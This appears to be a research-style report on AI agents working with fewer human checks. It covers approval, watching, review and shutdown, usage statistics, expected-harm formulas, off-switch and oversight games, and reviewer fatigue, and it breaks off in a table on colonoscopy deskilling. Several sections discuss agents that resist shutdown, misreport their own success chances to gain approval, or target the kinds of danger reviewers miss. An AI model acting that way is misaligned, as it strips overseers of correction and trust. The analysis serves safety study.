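# AI autonomy without human checks: its effects on risk and on control methods

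## What a human check is, and how often AI systems now work without one

A human check is any point where a person can approve, watch, review, correct or stop what an AI system does. With early chatbots, such checks were almost automatic, because the system produced text and nothing further happened until somebody read it and acted on it. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account, and acts on the results of each step before starting the next. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that companies now deploy such systems with "only limited or intermittent human oversight". An agent's autonomy is the amount it does between one human check and the next, and that amount is growing. Whether this growth increases risk depends on what the checks achieved and what else relied on them.

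### Four kinds of check

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) to free up disk space for a project that has run out. The agent lists the folders, finds one that no program seems to use, and prepares a command to delete it. The folder may be rubbish, or it may hold the only copy of last year's customer records.

A person can check this deletion in four ways:

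- **Approval** comes before the action. The agent halts, shows the command, and runs it only if the programmer agrees.
- **Watching** happens during the work. The agent runs its commands without asking, while the programmer follows them on the screen and breaks in if something looks wrong.
- **Review** comes afterwards, when the programmer reads through what the agent did before the result goes any further, for instance before the changed code reaches customers.
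- **The power to stop or undo** covers shutting the agent down, withdrawing its password, or restoring the folder from a backup.

Only approval reliably lets a person stop a deletion before it happens, and it requires an interruption every time. Someone watching the agent can stop a deletion only if they are looking at that moment and act faster than the command runs, which is unlikely. A later review will reveal the missing folder, but that helps only if someone kept a copy. Undoing the deletion also depends on what someone prepared before the agent started, so a team with good backups can safely skip some approvals that a team without them needs.

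Real products let users choose among these. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, other modes skip the prompt for file edits or for nearly all actions. Even the most permissive mode asks before deleting certain critical folders, but the user can turn that prompt off too.

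### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers decide how autonomous an agent is, separately from how capable it is. They sort agents into five levels according to the user's role. An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its plan or take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and works over long stretches, and can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work. An *approver* mainly agrees or refuses when the agent asks, and an *observer* watches. In the folder example, an operator deletes the folder at the agent's suggestion, while an observer learns from a log that the agent has deleted it.

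Agents need user approval at both ends of this scale. At the lowest level, the agent carries out none of its own suggestions until the user agrees, and Feng and colleagues count even a very capable agent as having low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The approver at the fourth level also accepts or rejects what the agent proposes, but the agent does a great deal between requests. How much it does between requests matters more for autonomy than whether it asks for approval at all.

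Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice because the same model, with the same tools and in the same environment, can run at any of the five levels. Developers can build a strong agent to stop for feedback at regular intervals, and can leave a weak one alone with a narrow job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency, and it can't damage customer records. An agent becomes dangerous when it runs for long periods between checks and has tools that can do damage.

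Developers can keep human checks as models improve, but they face growing pressure to reduce them, because an agent that asks before every step wastes much of the capability its customers paid for. The "user" in this scheme may also be another AI system, so an agent can have an approver and still work without any human check.

### Loss of control, and two kinds of safeguard

Loss of control is a larger worry than lost customer records, which are a bounded harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report, which draws on more than 100 experts, distinguishes two forms. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, for example by deceiving the people who monitor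 them or by resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. The report's main analysis covers only the active form, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the AI system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Human checks mostly affect the third condition. Letting an agent delete files without asking gives it more opportunity to do harm, but doesn't change its capabilities or propensities. Human checks are more directly connected to passive loss of control, because dropping them across a whole society is a large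 part of what the term describes.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others find such scenarios implausible. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), judged loss of control only weakly plausible on present evidence, but recommended continuing to monitor the components that would enable it, particularly as models become more autonomous.

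An AI system is *misaligned* if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. *Alignment methods* are meant to give a system the goals people intend, or make it reliably act as they intend, which includes staying responsive to human correction. *Control methods* are meant to keep a system from causing a catastrophe even if alignment has failed. Examples are monitoring the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and restricting a system's permissions. In the case of the folder, an alignment method makes the agent less inclined to delete what it does not understand, and a control method limits the damage if it tries. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem and AI control as a "nascent" field.

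### How much agents do between checks

The most detailed public evidence on autonomy in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on logs of millions of interactions with two of the company's own products, Claude Code and its public programming interface. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code. Thousands of customers run their own agents through the programming interface, where Anthropic sees only isolated tool calls, such as a single command, message or search. It sampled 998,481 of these calls. For privacy reasons, no researcher read the underlying data. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified how complex each task was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

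The study's main measure is the length of a turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across several model releases. If better models alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic suspects that experienced users were also trusting the agent more and giving it larger tasks. That reading is reasonable, but turn length is a rough measure. Faster models shorten turns without reducing autonomy, and the number of users was growing quickly.

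Experience changed how people checked:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with every action approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions of use) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people get used to the tool and stop paying attention. It is weaker evidence that they catch the problems that matter. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input anyway. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping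 a dangerous action is not a separate category, although some of the corrections may have done that.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. We would expect this if the interventions they stopped making had been unnecessary. But these staff know the tool unusually well, and Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so it could have counted a failed task as a success if the mistake left no trace in the session.

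On the public interface, some form of human involvement was least common on highly complex tasks, where it accompanied 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because, in its validation, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in this sample. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where people can test a result by running it. Habits formed there may not suit medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

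### Where things stood in late 2026

Later figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than a hundred. An expert's instruction led to about twelve actions and a novice's to about five. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Choosing which folder to delete would count as execution, so the agent would usually make that choice. The sample excludes sessions that run with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

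When users were still asked to approve actions, their approval had become almost automatic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), from March, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself, and the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some time either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. By December, new sessions used a second AI model instead of the user to review actions by default.

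Some agents now have no natural point at which a person would step in. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. By November Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) was explaining to developers how to build agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. Running indefinitely is easier than carrying out a long plan against opposition, but it means the task never ends, so a person can't wait until the end to review it. AI companies are delegating their own work too, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company giving AI systems a growing share of AI development.

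Human review after the fact has declined less than human approval, but it is under strain. In August, *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reported that developers still used manual checks to decide what code reached customers. In November, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures deserve some caution. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and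 more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents, which suggests a wider change in the trade rather than an effect of the agents.

People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some conclude that removing human checks can make things safer, because the checks are weak and take up time and attention. Someone who approves 97 of every 100 prompts stops few bad actions, delays all the good ones, and has less attention left for the rare decision that needs it. If the AI system is responding to a growing danger, such as an attack in progress, waiting for approval also does harm.

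The other is that human checks also support other safeguards. A control method that flags a suspicious command needs someone to look at the flag, and an alignment method needs people to notice what the system got wrong before anyone can train it to do better. Removing the person weakens these safeguards at the same time, perhaps without any visible accident, so the loss can be far greater than the bad actions that person used to catch.

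## When a human check reduces expected harm

A human check stops some dangerous actions. It also costs attention and time, and now and then the person blocks an action that was fine. A check pays when

p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·f·B + D

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The table applies this condition to the coding agent that is about to delete a folder, using illustrative figures.

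| Symbol | Meaning | Folder example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the action is dangerous | 1% |
| c | catch rate, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops | 60% |
| L | loss if a dangerous action goes ahead | $20,000 |
| k | cost of the reviewer's attention | $2 |
| f | share of good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks | 5% |
| B | benefit lost when a good action does not happen | $20 |
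| D | cost of the delay | $1 |

The inequality comes from comparing the action's expected value with and without a check. Without a check, the expected value is (1 − p)·B − p·L. With a check, a good action goes ahead only if the reviewer approves it, and a dangerous one only if the reviewer misses the danger, so the expected value is (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − c)·L − k − D. The check therefore changes the expected value by p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·B − k − D, and it is worthwhile when this difference is positive.

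For the folder, the check prevents $120 of expected loss and costs $3.99. If the agent is instead about to delete a temporary file it made a minute ago, p might be 1 in 100,000 and L might be $200. The check then prevents about a tenth of a cent of expected loss and still costs about $4.

Solving for p gives the probability of danger above which a check reduces expected harm: (k + D + f·B) / (c·L + f·B). With the folder's figures, this threshold is about 1 in 3,000. If the programmer approves almost everything and catches only 5% of dangerous deletions, it rises to about 1 in 250. The formula uses only the product of the catch rate and the loss, so halving either one raises the threshold by the same amount. The choice between human and AI reviewers therefore depends heavily on their measured catch rates.

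The harm from false alarms depends on B as well as f. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that could step in while another agent worked. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded without it, which is a high f. Yet no supervisor's interventions in those runs changed the outcome by more than 0.8 points, because the working agent usually finished the task anyway. The best supervisor prevented a net 29.1 points of damage across all 87 runs. Where a blocked action is permanently lost, false alarms at the same rate could outweigh the check's benefit.

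The harm from delay, D, is usually small, but it can be the largest term. If an attacker is copying files while the defending agent waits for permission, D includes the files lost in the meantime. A rival can also make delay more harmful. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, considers AI systems that would each wait for human approval if alone. Once each expects the other to act without asking, waiting becomes a disadvantage, and both may stop waiting.

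### Losses that cannot be undone

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, that designers always require approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but generally not for reversible ones. The inequality shows why this is roughly right. Suppose that after a bad action someone notices and repairs the damage with probability r, at a cost of R. The expected loss is then r·R + (1 − r)·L instead of L. If the folder has a backup that works 95% of the time and costs $50 to restore, approval prevents about $6.29 of loss, barely more than it costs. If the backup works 99% of the time, approval prevents $1.50 of loss, which is less than it costs. For an irreversible action r is zero, so only a check before the action can reduce the loss.

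Irreversibility also changes B. A person who wrongly blocks a permanent deletion can usually allow it the next day, so the mistake loses a day's benefit rather than all of it, whereas they can't undo a deletion they wrongly allowed.

The average outcome per action is a poor guide when a loss could be so large that nobody would be left to continue the work. If one action in 10,000 would cause such a loss, an agent that takes 10,000 unchecked actions has a 63% chance of causing one. A human check that catches 90% of these actions lowers the chance to about 10%, but few people would accept even that risk, whatever the average benefit per action.

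The word "always" in the rule of thumb is too strong, since most emails can do little harm. But the rule would rarely interrupt anyone. Only 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled looked irreversible, so it would produce fewer than one prompt per hundred actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a refinement that sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility. Fixed rules block the worst actions and approve the low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The sorting has to be accurate, because nobody reviews an action that the rules approve by mistake.

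### When reviewers' hours are fixed

Reviewers' time is often limited, but the inequality treats each check separately, as if the company could always buy another two minutes of attention. If a reviewer has one hour a day and 200 actions pass the test, k becomes the value of the best check the reviewer has to skip, rather than $2. The natural response is to rank checks by gain per minute. The folder check gains about $59 a minute, so it should come before a contract review that prevents $300 of loss but takes half an hour.

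Ranking questions works less well when agents can solve some of their problems themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person, who answers at most one question per period. Each agent can ask the person, search old records, or continue with other work. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score computed from each task alone always picks the right question to answer first.

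Their example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Only the person can answer task C. If only A and B are waiting, the person should take A first, because the expected total cost is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for taking B first. If C is also waiting, the person should take B first, at an expected total cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650 for taking A first, because A's agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free for C.

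Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the extra loss that arises when each pair of tasks shares one person. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on these values came within 0.07% of the lowest possible loss on average, and beat three common rules for when to ask by 18% to 31%. They also found that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it loses little while it waits for an answer, so a good agent may ask more questions than a bad one. The model covers missing information and assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it is relevant to k and D but not to the catch rate. In practice, incidents also cluster in time, so reviewers have the fewest hours to spare when the most are needed.

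### The off-switch game

An agent that can get around a human check can affect whether the check happens. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In the game, a robot can act at once, which is worth some amount U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U.

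Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 8 − 6 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a human who never errs, the human allows the action only when it is worth +10, which yields 8 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. The robot defers because the human's decision gives it useful information about U, not because it has any built-in respect for the off switch. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from waiting, and if it also expects the human to make mistakes, it does better by not waiting.

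If the human errs in either direction with probability e, deferring yields 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30, or 8 − 14e. This is better than acting when e is below 6/14, about 0.43. The calculation is the same as the inequality, with c = 1 − e, f = e and no penalty for attention or delay.

The threshold of 0.43, an error rate barely better than a coin's, depends on one action in five being dangerous. If only one in a hundred is, deferring gains 0.3 − 10.2e over acting, where e is the reviewer's error rate, so deferring is worse once e passes about 3%. This second case is closer to ordinary use, because most of what agents do is harmless. Real reviewers also tend to make one kind of error more often than the other. In the original example, a reviewer who approves nearly everything, catching 10% of bad actions and blocking 1% of good ones, gains only 0.52 over acting without review, and a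 small burden on the reviewer's attention would cancel that gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which the human mostly errs when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions track U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

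Designers could make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is also less useful. In simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result depends on its assumptions. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which an AI system learns what a person wants by interacting with them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that designers should allow for errors in the first version of an advanced system, and that the system should have a reason to let people redirect it despite those errors. If the robot has mistaken beliefs about what people might want, it may be confident when it should be unsure, and it then loses its reason to defer.

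*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* changes three other assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that getting feedback doesn't reduce utility. Each change can produce an optimal robot that is not fully corrigible, one that won't always let people correct it or shut it down. In a game of 100 rounds, for example, a robot that hears "shut off" after proposing one action does better by staying on and proposing another. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this case. When getting feedback reduces utility, the robot sometimes acts without asking, as the inequality implies it should. The failures were fairly mild because the robots tended to pause or act cautiously, and were unlikely to carry out the action that the human had refused.

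The human may also know less than the AI system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Code for the old version fails harmlessly on the wrong system, but code for the new version can crash the computer. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's best expected payoff is 1. If it runs the old code at once and waits only with the new code, the payoff is 7/4. So even a perfectly rational human can do better with an assistant that sometimes skips the check. Telling the human more does not reliably fix this, and the paper includes cases where a better-informed human led the assistant to defer less.

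### When disobedience helps

In the off-switch game, the human only approves or refuses. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives orders, some of them bad. She knows how much weight she puts on each feature of an outcome, but the robot has to infer those weights from her orders. An obedient robot does what she orders. An autonomous robot estimates her weights from every order so far and takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward expected from doing this instead of following the order.

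With a correct model of the human, the best robot of this second kind never has a negative autonomy advantage. It matches the obedient robot only if the human never errs. Any single order may be a mistake, but mistakes average out over many orders, so the robot eventually knows the human's preferences better than any one order reveals them. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are right. It gains most when the human errs often, though it then takes longer to learn her preferences.

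A robot that acts on its own judgment can do worse than an obedient one if its model of what the human wants is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than an obedient robot would have. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient robot, and disobeyed less than they would have with the correct model.

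The folder example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an agent has learned from a hundred of the programmer's orders that she likes free disk space and fast software, but its model cannot represent a legal duty to keep records. When she tells it to keep the folder, it takes the order for a mistake. It counts her correct refusals as errors, and so overestimates f, the term in the inequality for the rate at which she wrongly blocks good actions.

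Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is missing something. If the model is complete, a robot that picks the weights that best explain a single order should almost always agree with that order. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have agreed. If it often would have disagreed, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. This robot did better than the untested one when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

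### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a human who also has to decide where to direct attention. At each step, an already trained AI agent proposes an action and either *plays* (goes ahead) or *asks*. At the same moment, the human either *trusts* or *oversees*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so the human can't stop an agent that plays.

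Their first theorem is about an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. Write A for the agent's expected total reward and H for the human's. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **A shared potential.** A single function Φ tracks what either player gains by changing only their own behaviour. It follows that A = Φ + u and H = Φ + h, where u depends only on the human's behaviour and h only on the agent's.
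- **Ask-burden.** When the agent switches from asking to playing, h does not fall.

Overman and Bayati explain the second assumption as deferral being costly for the agent, but the formal condition concerns the human, who must not benefit from the questions in themselves. Given both assumptions,

if A(play) ≥ A(ask), then H(play) ≥ H(ask).

If the agent does at least as well with more autonomy, so does the human. The switch does not affect u, so the agent's gain equals the rise in Φ. The human gains the same amount plus the change in h, which is not negative.

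The theorem's result depends mostly on the second assumption. Given a shared potential, that assumption is equivalent to assuming that the human gains at least as much as the agent from every such switch. The theorem is therefore most useful for giving designers conditions to aim for. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, which makes u and h zero.

The second theorem uses such a reward, which subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees. Let S be the set of joint policies that never lead to an unsafe action, and let C(π) be the expected total subtracted for asking and overseeing under policy π. If S is not empty, the policy π* in S with the smallest C is an equilibrium within S, meaning that neither player can lower C alone without making an unsafe action possible. This holds because policies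 in S never incur the penalty for unsafe actions, so their expected shared reward is −C. Someone still has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

Overman and Bayati studied human checks on 144 tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services, with 114 tasks for training and 30 for testing. In one task, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say which invitation email counts or when access should end. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3 points. Never checking yields −32 points on average, checking every step about −18, and checking only the two ambiguous steps about +21.

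Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned separately, one as the agent and the other as the overseer, and their average reward on the test tasks rose from about −20 to +8.4. At risky steps, the agent asked about 99% of the time and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%, although in one of the ten training runs the agent asked at 19% of safe steps.

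The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate their checks under easy conditions. A language model played the human, so the overseer never got tired or distracted. A check always prevented the violation. Unchecked risky steps went wrong at least 70% of the time, and safe steps never did. At the first ambiguous step of the smart lock task, a check meant losing 6 points but prevented an expected loss of 32. Real agents, by contrast, mostly face dangers that are rare and hard to recognise.

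Asking also does little good if the human doesn't treat the question as a sign of danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse, which its operator can't see. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's next move is hazardous, which would be worth −840 to her, and a 70% chance that it is safe and worth +430. The average is +49, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it at once, but a question can't signal a hazard if the robot asks about everything.

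### Agents whose aims conflict with the human's

Overman and Bayati designed their game for passive loss of control, in which people trust an agent too much or can't keep up with it. Their guarantee does not cover an agent whose goals conflict with the human's. Only the ask-burden assumption excludes such an agent, because an agent that gains from hiding a harmful action violates it. The shared potential still allows h to fall by any amount when the agent stops asking.

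Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent harms the human by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ. This is reassuring when κ is tiny, but when the aims conflict, κ is as large as the stakes and the limit allows a catastrophe. The human also has no way to step in, because an agent with something to hide will play.

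Milder conflicts also cause trouble if the agent supplies the estimate of danger. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an agent that reports its own chance of success to a person who approves anything above a threshold. With the payoffs from the off-switch example, the right threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. The agent loses β times the square of the error in its report, and gains γ (here the value it puts on approval) if the person approves. With β = 1 and γ = 0.01, an agent whose true chance of success is between 0.65 and 0.75 does best by reporting 0.75, so even a slight preference for autonomy leads the person to approve bets that should be rejected.

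The catch rate also depends on whether the agent has conflicting aims. The inequality uses an average over the dangerous actions that happen to come up, but an agent with conflicting aims can choose which ones to try. If a reviewer catches all dangerous actions of nine kinds but misses all those of a tenth kind, the average catch rate may be 90%, but it is zero against an agent that knows about the gap and tries only the tenth kind.

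## Why people check less well as AI systems do more

The inequality in the last section treats the catch rate and the chance that an action is dangerous as independent, but people usually catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as those actions become rarer. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process because human operators are slow and make mistakes, then ask the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The better the automation works, the less the operators practise, and the less they know about the state of the plant when they suddenly have to act. The failures that reach them are also difficult, because the automation handles the easy ones.

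People who oversee AI agents are in a similar position. Their checks weaken for several reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

### Repetition and rare dangers

People who approve an agent's requests all afternoon tend to stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this *approval fatigue* in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, so they suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's actions become more complicated.

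Laboratory work on visual search suggests a possible cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering, but this link is a correlation, because experimenters can't control whether a person's mind wanders.

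Rarity also changes how people decide. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Older vigilance studies used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. In screening tasks, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays until the viewer moves on, yet people still miss targets. An approval prompt also stays until the person moves on.

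*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, raising their threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Miss rates in such studies can rise from 10% to 30–40%. Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies found larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published and that the true average may be lower. The higher threshold and wandering attention probably both contribute, since wandering attention alone should also have made people worse at telling targets from other items.

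When reviewers raise their threshold for stopping an action, they block fewer safe actions but miss more dangerous ones. As a simple model, suppose a reviewer scores each action by how suspicious it seems. Safe actions average 0 and dangerous ones 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who stops everything above 1.25 catches 89% of dangerous actions and blocks 11% of safe ones. If months of harmless requests lead the reviewer to raise the threshold to 2.05, they catch only 67% of dangerous actions and block 2% of safe ones.

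This adjustment would make sense if both kinds of mistake cost the same. But for the folder in the last section, missing a dangerous deletion costs $20,000 and blocking a safe one costs $20. If one deletion in a hundred is dangerous, the best threshold is about 0.3. At that threshold, the reviewer would block 37% of safe deletions, which few people would keep doing for long.

A more reliable AI system can lower the catch rate and still leave fewer dangerous actions undetected. Suppose the share of dangerous actions falls from 10% to 1%, and the catch rate falls from 89% to 67%. Undetected dangerous actions then fall from about 11 per 1,000 to about 3. The check loses most of its value, because it stops about 7 dangerous actions per 1,000 instead of 89. But if the company responds by giving the agent more important work, where a mistake does more than about three times as much harm, the expected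 harm is higher than it was with the less reliable agent. Managers may not notice, because they may still think their reviewers catch 89%.

### Relying on the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the system has raised no alarm. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which even professional pilots did this, with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the fault was available to them. *Anchoring* is the tendency to agree with the machine's answer because one saw it before forming one's own. A programmer who reads "this folder is unused" starts from that claim and may never ask what the folder could be for.

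*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studied how software developers oversee coding agents in their own work. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks in which people verify outputs. Their study partly fills the gap this leaves, but it is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often developers catch faults.

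People who only monitor also lose track of what is happening, which human-factors researchers call the *out-of-the-loop* problem. They have to work out why each step happened, while someone carrying out the steps would already know. The developers in the study became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites more direct evidence from eye tracking, in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when software was detecting growths for them. This saves effort if the software finds every growth, but it may make viewers less likely to notice any it misses.

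### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when AI does part of their work also comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021, comparing procedures performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

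Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, objects that nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, that the patients before and after may have differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The later group did contain more men, but men have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised detection and can't explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these were too rare for the study to detect a modest decline.

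A larger trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
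|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

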